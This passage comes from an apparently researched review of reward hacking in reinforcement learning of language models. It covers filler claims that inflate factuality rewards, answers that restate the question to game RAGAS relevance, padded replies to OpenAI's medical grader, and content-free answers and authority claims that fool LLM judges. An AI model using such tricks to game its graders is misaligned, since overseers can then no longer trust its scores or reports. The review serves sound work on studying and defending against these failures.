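| Long, mostly wrong | 10 of 25 | 0.38 | 0.023 | 6 |
| Long, mostly right | 30 of 40 | 0.73 | 0.006 | 25 |

A weight of 0.1 should be enough for the last answer, since 25 irrelevant claims would be hard for any judge to miss, but it is much too small for the first. A developer could raise μ until it is large enough for the short answer, but it would then be far larger than necessary for the long ones.

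*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about weighted rewards in general. In its mathematical model of GRPO, the weight at which a secondary reward takes over differs between prompts, and for some mixtures of prompts, any weight above zero lets it take over on at least one. In its experiments, changing the weights affected when the takeover began but not the final result of training.

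### An attempt to reproduce the result

Amatya and colleagues retrained five published methods for making models more factual, including this one, all starting from the same Llama model. For this one, they used the released settings, with λ at 0 and μ at 0.1, but trained for 400 steps instead of about 3,700 and adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

Fine-tuning hardly changed the model's accuracy. It went from 35.1% to 34.2% on about 490 requests for biographies, and from 61.8% to 62.4% on about 250 other requests for facts.

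Amatya and colleagues also had a language model label each claim as relevant or irrelevant to the request. By these labels, 36% of the trained model's biographies contained at least one irrelevant claim. For all the methods that wrote long answers, the figure was between 36% and 46%. The reward also rose with the number of irrelevant claims in an answer, as the formula implies. They describe this as reward hacking.

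However, their own numbers don't show that training caused the filler. They trained first without the relevance term and then again with it, so the two runs can be compared directly. The table gives the average number of supported claims per answer and how many of those were filler. The starting model's figures come from a slightly larger set of requests.

| Model | Biographies: supported | Biographies: filler | Other requests: supported | Other requests: filler |
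|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.0 | 1.4 | 19.9 | 4.0 |
| Trained without relevance term | 10.5 | 1.1 | 18.2 | 4.8 |
| Trained with relevance term | 10.1 | 1.0 | 17.7 | 4.4 |

The starting model already wrote filler. Training reduced it slightly on biographies and increased it slightly on the other requests, and the relevance term made almost no difference in either case. The study therefore shows that filler raises the reward and is common, but not that this policy learned to write more of it.

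Some answers do look like the one about Leon Wildes. When asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, the model said it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. That answer scored 0.93 on the accuracy term. For a humorist called Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple in China and scored 0.84. Both answers come from the run without the relevance term. With that term, losing the comparison would have lowered each answer's reward by at most 0.1.

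### Why the two studies disagree

The most likely explanation is too little training. The average reward rose by only 0.014 over the 400 steps of the reproduction, so the policy had barely begun to learn from it. Amatya and colleagues say that their run used a tenth of the original training budget and doesn't test the method as a whole. Because the reward hardly moved, we also can't learn much from this run about how a policy would exploit it.

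Even so, nobody else seems to have matched the original gain with this formula. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) used the same three terms as a baseline for their own method. Training barely changed the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, which went from 62.9% to 63.0%, but a measure of how many supported claims the answers contained rose from 67.7 to 80.6 out of 100. On one set of especially hard questions, accuracy fell from 58.9% to 50.1% while this measure rose from 59.8 to 84.4. Luo and colleagues don't give their weights, so they may have put more weight on detail. They also didn't measure relevance, so the extra claims could have been filler or useful information. Researchers also tend to tune a baseline less carefully than their own method. Chen, Asai and colleagues got a large fall in errors from a VeriScore reward, which suggests that big gains in accuracy are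 possible with enough training.

The original study and the reproduction used the same weights, so the weights alone can't explain the different results. But they help explain why a short run would show so little effect from the relevance term. In the reproduction, the judge preferred the policy's answer about a third of the time, so the term contributed about 0.03 to an average reward of about 0.3.

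In GRPO, the influence of each reward term depends on how much it varies within a group of answers. The relevance term is either 0 or 0.1, so its standard deviation can't exceed 0.05. *AeSlides* (2026), which trains models to lay out presentation slides, found that one component of a summed reward dominates once its standard deviation is about three times that of the others. Four answers with accuracy terms of 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 would have a standard deviation of 0.16, more than three times the relevance term's maximum. If the judge gives all four answers the same verdict, the relevance term has no effect on the update. That would happen in at least a fifth of groups if each answer had a one-in-three chance of winning.

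The effect of a weak reward term can still add up over thousands of training steps, which would fit the 11-point rise in win rate that Chen and colleagues found. But making the term much stronger can make answers less accurate. When Chen, Asai and colleagues used only a judge's rating of overall quality as the reward, the share of incorrect claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%.

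The studies also measured different things. GPT-4o compared whole answers, while Amatya and colleagues labeled single claims. An answer can easily win a comparison and still contain a few irrelevant claims, especially if the other answer has some too. In both training and the final test, the other answer always came from the starting model, which wrote plenty of filler. The relevance term therefore only requires an answer to be better than the starting model's, which is a much lower standard than having no filler.

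Finally, the reproduction used a strict definition of relevance. Human annotators had to mark a claim irrelevant if it was mainly about a related person or place, if it added detail that the request didn't ask for, or if they were unsure. Two of the researchers checked 300 claims by these rules. Where they agreed, they confirmed 99% of the claims that the language model had marked relevant but only 55% of those it had marked irrelevant. Nearly half of the flagged claims in that sample were therefore relevant even by the strict definition, so the true amount of filler is probably lower than the published figures. Chen and colleagues were more tolerant because they think a developer might reasonably want additional related information. An answer that turns from Leon Wildes to immigration law fails by either standard, but a sentence about the law school he attended might pass by theirs and fail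 by the stricter one.

### Changing what earns credit

If no single weight suits every question, a developer can instead change the rule for giving credit. *GDPO* reports that a policy often maximizes the easier of two rewards whatever their weights, and suggests giving the easier reward only when the answer does well enough on the harder one. Here, an answer would get credit for accuracy only if the judge preferred it. The Wildes answer would then probably get no reward. But adding filler to an answer that already wins its comparison could still raise its reward, as long as the answer kept winning.

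Chen, Asai and colleagues used an all-or-nothing reward to remove the incentive for filler more completely. A model compares the whole answer with web documents and returns 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. Adding a true filler claim can't raise this reward, because it can't cancel out an error elsewhere in the answer. After training with it, Qwen3-8B's claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while its correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Its win rate on AlpacaEval fell slightly, from 54.7% to 53.9%.

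However, this reward brings back the first shortcut, because an answer with fewer claims has fewer chances to contain an error. When the KL penalty was too weak, the model started writing very short, uninformative answers. Under its instructions, the verifier also accepts any claim that the documents neither support nor contradict, so a policy could in principle get the top score with invented details too obscure to appear in the documents.

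Another option is to count only the facts an answer should contain. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards a model for covering a list of verified facts about the question, so a claim that isn't on the list adds nothing to that part of the reward. But the reward also includes the average truthfulness of all the claims in the answer, which a safe filler claim would raise. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) scores answers by how many points they cover on a checklist written for each question. When coverage was the only reward, the answers became less grounded in their sources on tests similar to the training data.

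A second score can therefore close a shortcut that a developer already knows about, as the relevance term seems to have done for answers that change the subject, but it doesn't reveal the next one. Before GPT-4o compared the answers, the worst of the five trained models looked like the most accurate on the accuracy and detail scores. Repetition could be the next shortcut. Amatya and colleagues found an answer, from another of the five methods, in which VeriScore counted the same statement twice because the wording differed by one letter. Both copies were true and relevant, so the accuracy and detail terms would reward a policy for repeating itself, and the relevance term would penalize the repetition only if the judge detected it.

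## How can similarity checks be gamed?

Chen and colleagues measured relevance by having a model compare two answers. RAGAS instead has a model reconstruct questions from the answer, then compares their embeddings with that of the real question. A policy trained on this score is rewarded for text that makes the question easy to guess, even if the text doesn't answer it. Other rewards measure how closely an answer resembles a reference answer, and policies have exploited those in several training runs.

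### Restating the question

The easiest way to make a question recoverable from an answer is to repeat the question in it. No published run appears to have trained a model on the RAGAS relevance score, so the table uses invented cosines to show how the formula behaves. The example question is who directed *Oppenheimer* and who plays the title role. The example assumes that the scoring model flags none of the answers as noncommittal.

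| Answer | Cosines | Relevance | Faithfulness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christopher Nolan directed *Oppenheimer*, and Cillian Murphy plays the title role. | 0.97, 0.96, 0.95 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.96 |
| James Cameron directed *Oppenheimer*, and Tom Cruise plays the title role. | 0.97, 0.96, 0.95 | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| *Oppenheimer* has a director, and an actor plays the title role. | 0.96, 0.95, 0.94 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 |
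| Christopher Nolan and Cillian Murphy. | 0.72, 0.65, 0.58 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.65 |

The false answer scores as high on relevance as the true one because the reconstructed questions don't contain the names, but multiplying by faithfulness removes its reward. The third answer is uninformative but does well on both scores, because the passage supports it and it repeats the wording of the question. The two bare names answer the question correctly but score much lower, because a model can't reconstruct the user's question from the names alone.

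If these four answers formed a GRPO group with the product as the reward, the full answer would get an advantage of +0.82, the empty one about +0.80, and the bare names only +0.03. When Pham and colleagues rewarded faithfulness alone, Llama-3.1-8B learned to write "A film was made." Adding the RAGAS relevance score would penalize that sentence, but the model might instead learn to write an equally empty one that repeats the question.

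The rule for noncommittal answers offers only limited protection, since an answer keeps its score if even one generation is unflagged. Restating the question is also common in good answers, so GRPO would only have to reinforce a habit the model already has.

### Admitting that the documents lack the answer

RAGAS gives evasive answers a score of zero. If this score were used as a reward, it would discourage a justified "the documents do not say" as strongly as an unjustified refusal.

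The faithfulness score may penalize the same honesty. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) applied RAGAS faithfulness, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, to 20 responses to questions that the supplied information only partly covered. RAGAS scored all 20 below 1, including five in which the author had found no unsupported or added claims. It treated advice, arithmetic on supplied figures and even "I don't have that information" as unsupported. The sample is small and another judge might be more lenient. The study concludes that such metrics are unsuitable where withholding an answer is correct, but doesn't call this a flaw, because RAGAS measures whether a response stays within its context.

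Together, the two scores can reward a guess more than an honest answer. If the passage names Nolan but not the lead actor, an honest policy answers that Nolan directed the film and that the documents don't say who plays the title role. If the judge counts that admission as an unsupported statement, faithfulness is 0.5. A policy that invents an actor also gets 0.5 if the judge catches the invention, but gets 1 if the judge misses it. The invented answer scores high on relevance because it addresses the whole question, while the honest answer may score zero.

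Some other relevance judges create the same incentive. The prompt in Langfuse's *Answer relevance evaluation for LLM applications* marks a refusal as not relevant "even if refusing was appropriate". This definition is reasonable when a developer reports relevance alongside other scores, but it would be a poor reward on its own.

Two benchmarks treat refusals more sensibly. *MTRAG* (2025), which tests multi-turn conversations, first uses a separate judge to detect "I don't know" responses, with an accuracy above 97%. A refusal then scores 1 if the question is unanswerable and 0 if it is answerable, and an attempt to answer an unanswerable question scores 0. *CRAG* (2024) gives 1 for a perfect answer, 0.5 for an acceptable one, 0 for a missing one and −1 for an incorrect one. If a guess is perfect with probability *p* and otherwise incorrect, its expected score is

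*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

so guessing beats refusing only when the guess is more likely right than wrong. Both schemes need labels that RAGAS was designed to do without. MTRAG needs to know which questions are answerable, and CRAG needs to know which answers are correct.

### What embeddings miss

The RAGAS relevance score compares the user's question with questions reconstructed from the answer, so it can miss an answer to a slightly different question if the embedding model represents the two questions similarly. Suppose a user asks which patients should not take a drug, and the answer lists the patients who should. The reconstructed question differs from the real one only by the word "not", so the cosine similarity will probably stay high.

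Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a deployed check that compares an instruction with a rewritten version and should raise an alarm when their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. The check missed all 56 edits that changed an instruction's meaning, none of which scored below 0.83. One edit changed an instruction to withhold a study drug from participants with chest tightness into an instruction to administer it, and scored 0.96. The check did worst on edits that weakened "must" to "should" or changed a quantity.

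Similarity checks can also miss changed facts. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, gave an embedding model a text, a near-copy with one false fact (such as "beryllium surface" for "magnesium surface"), and a faithful rewrite. The model rated the false near-copy as more similar to the original than the faithful rewrite in 99.58% of 8,327 cases. The average cosine similarity was 0.99 for the near-copies and 0.83 for the rewrites. The rewrites were about five times as long as the originals, which explains part of the gap, and the model had only 80 million parameters. But retraining it on such examples only raised the share of correct choices from 0.42% to 29.37%.

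Larger comparisons of models found similar weaknesses. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 widely used embedding models on financial text and found that they generally did poorly with numerical details, such as whether a market share grew by 2% or 20%. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) found that most general-purpose models failed a simple comparison involving negation. In *Sentence Smith* (2025), though, models erred in only 29% of negation cases, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the test.

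Frias offers an explanation for such differences. People can reverse a sentence's meaning by changing one word, but they usually paraphrase it by changing most of them. A test made of naturally written examples therefore makes embeddings look worse than they are, because cosine similarity partly measures shared wording. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two best of nine configurations separated them with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.90. However, each condition had only ten pairs, and the configuration used in the deployed check was close to chance overall. A better embedding model would probably help, but a policy in training can still keep the user's words and change the one that determines the meaning.

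### Training on similarity to a reference

These weaknesses matter more when a reward compares the answer itself with a reference answer. OpenAI's fine-tuning service allowed word-overlap measures such as BLEU and ROUGE as rewards, but not cosine similarity. Researchers who used similarity as a reward elsewhere got mixed results.

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, compared four rewards by running GRPO on the same questions and writing tasks:

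- ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words shared with the reference
- BERTScore, which compares embeddings of the individual words in the two texts
- GRM-Llama-3B, a model of general human preferences that doesn't see the reference
- PrefBERT, their own 150-million-parameter model, which reads the reference and the answer and predicts a quality rating

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5, and four of the researchers did the same for 150 prompts without seeing which model had written which answer.

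| Reward | GPT-4 rating | Human rating | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| GRM-Llama-3B | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |

During training, the BERTScore reward rose by 0.25, but GPT-4 rated the answers slightly lower than before and people saw almost no change. The GPT-4 rating of the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 3.21 to 2.47 under BERTScore and to 2.62 under ROUGE-L. The models trained on these two rewards tended to write generic answers. For example, when asked to categorize three AI technologies, they defined them instead. *Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, an earlier draft by Liang, Li and colleagues, also reports that the answers often reworded the prompt without giving details.

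The draft also includes an example in which BERTScore gave a poor response and a better one nearly the same score. A prompt asked for a 66-word appeal to save the television series *The Exorcist*. One response argued for 688 words that the request made no sense, while another made the appeal in 58 words. People rated the first response 1 and the second 4. BERTScore gave the first 0.82 and the second 0.80, while PrefBERT gave them 0.45 and 0.82.

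PrefBERT therefore looks like a better reward, probably because it learned from quality ratings and doesn't measure resemblance alone. The human result is less certain than it looks in the table. The PrefBERT model's published overall rating is 3.36, but its ratings on the three datasets range from 3.5 to 3.6, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. The preference model failed in another way. By step 60, the policy trained with it was writing answers of the maximum permitted length, which GPT-4 rated highly but people didn't.

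Embedding similarity can work when the reward also includes other checks. Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, trained a model to explain answers to Italian medical-school entrance questions, with explanations by human tutors as references. All the explanations resembled one another, so raw cosines were high whatever the model wrote. They therefore used

*R* = 4[cos(*v*, *v*_ref) − cos(*v*, *v*_avg)]

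where *v* is the embedding of the model's explanation, *v*_ref that of the tutor's explanation and *v*_avg the average embedding of a random sample of explanations. With invented values, a generic explanation with cosines of 0.80 to the reference and 0.76 to the average earns 0.16, while a specific one with 0.85 and 0.65 earns 0.80. The subtraction penalizes exactly the kind of generic text that BERTScore seems to have encouraged. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) uses the same correction in a reward for consensus statements.

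The correct exam answer earned a separate point, so a fluent explanation of the wrong answer earned much less. Three judge models compared the explanations and ranked those trained with the similarity reward highest, with an Elo rating (a score computed from wins and losses) of 1554, against 1507 for ROUGE-L and 1481 for a reward from a language-model judge. Accuracy was about 58% under all three rewards. No people rated the explanations, and Pappone and colleagues concede that a policy could still game the reward.

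Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, found a flaw specific to multilingual embeddings. They trained a model on Tibetan translation and headline writing, with cosine similarity to a reference as a reward. Multilingual embeddings put a sentence close to its translation, so a text that mixes Tibetan and Chinese can still score well, and the model often wrote such text. Adding a simple check of the script prevented this. Average similarity on the translation task then rose from 0.56 to 0.72, and BLEU, which wasn't part of the reward, rose from 0.40 to 0.45.

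Models can also raise their scores by padding their output. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to criticize answers and rewarded it for covering the points that human critics had made. Extra criticisms couldn't lower this reward, so the model wrote far too many. Switching to a score that also penalized unmatched points helped for a while, but with longer training the model began to repeat identical criticisms. In *CoRe* (2026), a policy that rewrote video search queries learned to add clauses naming several things the user might have meant, because the relevance model gave slightly higher scores to queries with more matching keywords.

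### OpenAI's medical grader

OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a similar failure. The policy, o4-mini, read a description of a patient and had to reply with exactly one phrase, such as a diagnosis or treatment. The dataset had 100 training cases and 100 test cases, each with a reference answer. The first grader combined fuzzy string matching with exact matching, and the reward hardly improved.

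OpenAI then had GPT-4.1 compare each reply with the reference and add up credit:

- 0.15 for an exact match
- 0.35 for a clinical synonym
- 0.35 for a disease in the same family
- 0.15 for a partly overlapping term
- −0.10 for a completely unrelated reply

The policy began to pad its replies with synonyms, doses and whole treatment plans, and scores sometimes rose by 20 to 30 percentage points without any gain in clinical accuracy. When the reference answer was to continue unfractionated heparin, one reply added warfarin, a minimum duration and a target range for a blood test. When the reference answer was just aspirin, another reply gave a dose and added nitroglycerin. This worked because the rubric adds up the credit from each rule and deducts nothing for extra material. A longer reply has more chances to satisfy each rule, so the policy can name two likely drugs instead of choosing one.

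The revised grader puts each reply into one of six levels, from the same concept (1.00) to unrelated (0), so partial credits no longer accumulate. This clinical score makes up 90% of the total, and the other 10% depends on how few characters would have to change to turn the reply into the reference, so padding slightly lowers the score. OpenAI also added worked examples and a deduction of 0.05 for omitting an important word such as "acute". One worked example contradicts that rule by scoring "pancreatitis" against "acute pancreatitis" at 0.843, without the deduction.

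After training with the new grader, the model averaged about 0.72 on the test cases over three runs, compared with 0.67 before training. The same grader supplied both the reward and these scores, so the comparison can't show whether the model had found another loophole. OpenAI had used o3 to check the grader and recommends review by medical experts for real applications. The trained model also still padded some answers. When the reference answer was "acute rheumatic fever", it added the bacterial cause and the immune mechanism, and still scored 0.85.

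## How does a model find a judge's mistakes?

Copying and padding can raise a score even when the judge applies its definition correctly. A policy can also raise its score by writing answers that the judge accepts but should reject under its instructions. Training reinforces only what the policy writes, so the policy can learn to exploit an error only if its own answers sometimes trigger it. Most of the evidence comes from judges that compare an answer with a known correct one, usually in mathematics, rather than from faithfulness judges.

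### Answers with no content

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered the problem when a training run collapsed. They were training a policy, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer 30,000 questions. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, was given each question and checked whether the policy's answer matched a reference answer. During training, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, despite a small KL penalty. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of its answers were the same short phrase introducing a line of reasoning, with no reasoning or result after it. The rest were mostly similar phrases. The judge accepted about 90% of these answers.

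Zhao and colleagues then tried ten content-free answers, including punctuation marks and opening phrases in several languages, on other judges, using five sets of questions. The average false-positive rate, meaning the share of bad answers a judge accepts, was 67% for Qwen2.5-72B, 15% for GPT-4o and 12% for Claude 4 Sonnet. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer judges may do better.

The errors often disappeared when Zhao and colleagues left the question out of the judge's prompt. On school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate fell from 88% to zero. They suspect that a capable judge sometimes solves the problem itself and compares the reference with its own solution instead of checking the policy's answer. On more general questions the rate fell only from 62% to 50%, so this can't be the whole explanation.

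To fix this, they retrained a judge with content-free answers as examples of wrong ones. They had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each, and added these to 160,000 ordinary graded answers. A judge with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the combined data, accepted 0.1% of the content-free test answers on average and still agreed with human graders as well as GPT-4o did. However, most of the improvement came from training on ordinary graded answers. The model it started from accepted 12.6%, and an existing judge trained from the same model on only the 160,000 ordinary examples accepted 1.1%. The added examples made more difference in the worst case, where they reduced the acceptance rate from 11.5% to 2.9%.

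Zhao and colleagues tested the new judge on fixed answers but didn't repeat the collapsed run with it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a similar remedy that researchers did test in training. With the original judge, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Retraining the judge on short strings it had wrongly accepted prevented all eight collapses seen across two datasets. But the retrained judges still accepted other strings, found in a new search, between 9% and 31% of the time.

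### Random errors and repeatable ones

A judge can make many errors without misleading a policy, as long as the errors are random. Suppose it accepts a wrong answer with probability ρ₊ and rejects a right one with probability ρ₋, whatever else the answer contains. A right answer then earns 1 − ρ₋ on average and a wrong one earns ρ₊, so the gap between them is

*J* = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋

Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that wrongly accepted 33.6% of answers to a set of mathematics problems and wrongly rejected 16.2%. If those errors were random, *J* would be 0.50. Right answers would still earn more than wrong ones on average, so the policy would still learn the right behavior, but more slowly.

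Real judges' errors usually depend on something in the answer, and the policy can learn to put it there. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared these errors with random ones by adding artificial flaws to an exact checker of decimal arithmetic. Moderate random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final result. When the checker accepted any answer containing a particular word, the result depended on the word. The policy learned to begin with a polite opening word and then mostly did the arithmetic properly, but when the word was the name of a programming language, it wrote pretend code and made up the output. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy levelled off at 64.3% with the polite word and fell to 0.6% with the programming language's name, compared with 85.6% under the exact checker.

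The loss of accuracy followed the product of how often the starting policy used the word and how much advantage it gained by using it. The checker's overall error rate at the start of training didn't predict the outcome, and some runs collapsed even though the checker had at first accepted very few wrong answers. When the flaw worked only half the time, the policy didn't learn to exploit it.

### Exposure

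Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested a similar idea on real judges with flaws that nobody had added. Their patterns are kinds of bad answer, such as a lone symbol or an instruction addressed to the grader. A pattern's exposure is

exposure = *p* × FPR

where *p* is the share of the starting policy's answers that follow the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for it. Lyu and colleagues sampled 256 answers per training step, so they multiply the product by 256 to get the expected number of rewarded answers of that kind per step.

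One of their runs shows why the judge's false-positive rate isn't enough. The first pattern in the table is a claim to special authority for saying that the answer is correct. The second is a statement that the answer is correct and provable, without a proof. Neither contains any mathematics.

| Pattern | Share of the policy's answers | Share the judge accepts | Rewarded answers per step |
|---|---|---|---|
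| Claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.3 |
| Promise of a proof | 0.59% | 90% | 1.4 |

The promise of a proof was more likely to fool the judge, but the policy wrote it only about 1.5 times per step at first, compared with 5.5 times for the claim of authority. The claim of authority therefore earned rewards more than twice as fast, and each reward made it more common. The policy had begun to exploit it by step 60, and the promise of a proof later disappeared from its answers. Testing only the judge would have made the promise of a proof seem the greater risk.

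### Testing the prediction

To test whether exposure predicts exploitation in general, Lyu and colleagues varied how often the policy produced each pattern while keeping the judge the same. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the policy, a small model called Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on 2,000 examples. These were the model's own correct answers, except for some that they had replaced with bad answers following 14 patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and they rotated these doses across three versions of the policy so that every pattern appeared once at each dose.

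They then measured how often each version produced each pattern and recorded the exposures before training began. Training lasted 300 steps of GRPO, with the judge's verdict as the only reward and no KL penalty. A rule-based checker identified the correct answers but didn't contribute to the reward. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited when the share of test answers that followed it and passed the judge despite being wrong rose by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive tests.

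The 36 main runs used seven judges. Twenty-four runs covered every combination of four judges, hard or easy problems, and the three versions of the policy. Nine used the other three judges and only hard problems. The last three were controls whose fine-tuning data contained no bad answers.

Policies exploited the judge in 12 runs. The table shows how well measurements taken before training predicted what happened. The last column gives the AUROC for separating exploited patterns from the rest in the first 24 runs. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

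| Measurement | Runs in which it named the first exploited pattern | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Policy's frequency alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's overall accuracy | – | 0.379 |

The false-positive rate does almost as well as exposure in the last column because many of the 14 patterns were rarely accepted by the judges and so were easy to rule out. It did much worse at distinguishing among the patterns a judge often accepted. In 5 of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest frequency, but it had the highest product of the two.

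A judge's ordinary accuracy was a misleading guide to whether policies would exploit it. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had already studied two of the judges in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, having fine-tuned one from the other to grade mathematics better. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate, but only the policy trained with it learned to exploit its judge. Lyu and colleagues saw a similar pattern on hard problems, where policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone symbol on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original.

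Exposure also predicted roughly when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, it began at a step close to 280 divided by the exposure, so doubling the exposure about halved the time. This fits an explanation in which exploitation begins once a pattern has been rewarded a few hundred times, though the actual count ranged from 234 to 804. For the run with the claim of authority, the formula predicted step 82, with a 90% range from 44 to 153.

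About a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs were bad answers, which is far from normal training data. To address this, Lyu and colleagues ran six more experiments, each with only two patterns that together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that one pattern had the higher exposure and the other had either the higher false-positive rate or the higher frequency. In all six, the policy exploited the higher-exposure pattern first. The earlier example comes from one of these runs.

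### Why exploitation appeared only on hard problems

All 12 runs in which the policy exploited the judge used the hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. No policy exploited the judge on the easy problems, which the original policy had solved five to seven times in eight attempts, although some patterns had exposures as high as 9.4.

The GRPO formula explains much of this. When rewards are 0 or 1 and the judge accepts a share *q* of a group of eight answers, each accepted answer gets the advantage

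*A* = √(7(1 − *q*) / (8*q*))

In the usual formula, an accepted answer's advantage is 1 − *q*, its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The standard deviation is √(8*q*(1 − *q*)/7) when the software divides by 7 instead of 8 to compute the variance. If the judge accepts only one of the eight answers, and it is a bad one, *q* is 1/8 and that answer's advantage is 2.47. If the judge also accepts six others, *q* is 7/8 and the bad answer's advantage is only 0.35.

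Early in training, the judges that policies could exploit accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. An accepted bad answer therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on a hard problem and 0.7 to 0.8 on an easy one, or about 2.6 times as much on the hard problem. The judges were equally likely to accept bad answers on both, so the difference comes from how many of the policy's other answers they accepted. If the advantage were not divided by the standard deviation, as in some versions of GRPO, it would be about twice as large on hard problems.

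The formula covers only the occasions on which the judge accepts the bad answer. It sometimes rejects the answer, which then gets a negative advantage. Averaged over both outcomes, the advantage is proportional to

(FPR − *q*) / √(*q*(1 − *q*))

so a pattern gains only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's average answer. At *q* = 0.21, the claim of authority, with its false-positive rate of 0.61, has an average advantage of about +0.98. At *q* = 0.64, a typical value for the easy problems, its average advantage is −0.06. On easy problems, training would therefore slightly discourage the same bad answer that takes over on hard ones. Weighting this average advantage by the pattern's frequency gave a slightly better AUROC than exposure, 0.993, mainly because it correctly ranked the easy-problem patterns lower.

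The hard and easy problems came from different mixtures of sources, and no run compared the two within a single source, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

### After the first exploit

Exposure predicts which pattern a policy exploits first, but another pattern can later replace it. In four of the two-pattern runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with the lower false-positive rate. In three of those four, the one with the higher rate had replaced it by step 300.

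The average advantage also explains this. At the start, the judge accepts about a fifth of the answers, so patterns with false-positive rates of 0.61 and 0.90 both do much better than average. Once the first pattern fills most of each group, the average acceptance rate approaches 0.61. That pattern then gains almost nothing, while the other still scores well above average, provided the policy still writes it occasionally. A judge's false-positive rates therefore matter more as training goes on, but the policy's starting habits determine which patterns last long enough to benefit.

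Blocking a single pattern did little to stop the policy from exploiting the judge. Lyu and colleagues repeated four of the runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. In two of them, the rule blocked the pattern the judge accepted most often, but the policy had exploited a different pattern in the original run and did so again. In the other two, the rule blocked the pattern the policy had exploited first, and the policy exploited another one only 10 or 20 steps later than in the original run.

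Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in three of these four runs, while the false-positive rate did not predict it in any. In the run where exposure was wrong, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time and the policy's average answer 26% of the time, so the policy had almost nothing to gain from using the pattern.

### Exploits that nobody planted

The main limitation of this work is that the policy hardly ever produced the patterns until Lyu and colleagues taught it to. Among 174,760 answers from the original model, only 19 followed any of the 14 patterns. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, their combined exposure would have been below 0.03, about 70 times lower than that of any pattern exploited first. The three control runs showed no exploitation within 300 steps. If the timing formula held at such low exposures, which nobody has tested, exploitation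 would take about 10,000 steps.

The results therefore show which flaw a policy finds when it could find several, but not how often an ordinary policy could find one. The policy was also small, the problems all had whole-number answers, and the 12 runs in which the policy exploited a flaw started from only three versions of it.

Other policies have found judges' errors without such help. Zhao and colleagues' run collapsed even though nobody had added bad answers to the training data. Huang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter policy began to exploit the fine-tuned judge after about 450 steps, by writing either a single symbol or long strings of gibberish. Its reward rose sharply, while its correctness, as judged by GPT-4o, eventually fell steeply. Lyu and colleagues' control runs may have been too short, or their policy too small, for similar exploits to appear.

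*Gaia2* (2026), which tests agents that carry out tasks with software tools, reports that an agent learned to insert increasingly complicated code into messages and other actions where it didn't belong. The judge then accepted wrong actions. Adding a general check on the style of the agent's output stopped this.

A model can find a judge's mistake more easily when it already often behaves in the way that exploits it. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. Software identified exactly which features of the request had determined the decision, so they could measure how accurate each explanation was. One reward depended only on whether the features in an explanation were enough to determine the decision, so citing irrelevant features didn't lower it. Over 150 steps, this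 reward reached 0.94, while the accuracy of the explanations fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The explanations came to cite about eight features, when as few as three could be relevant.

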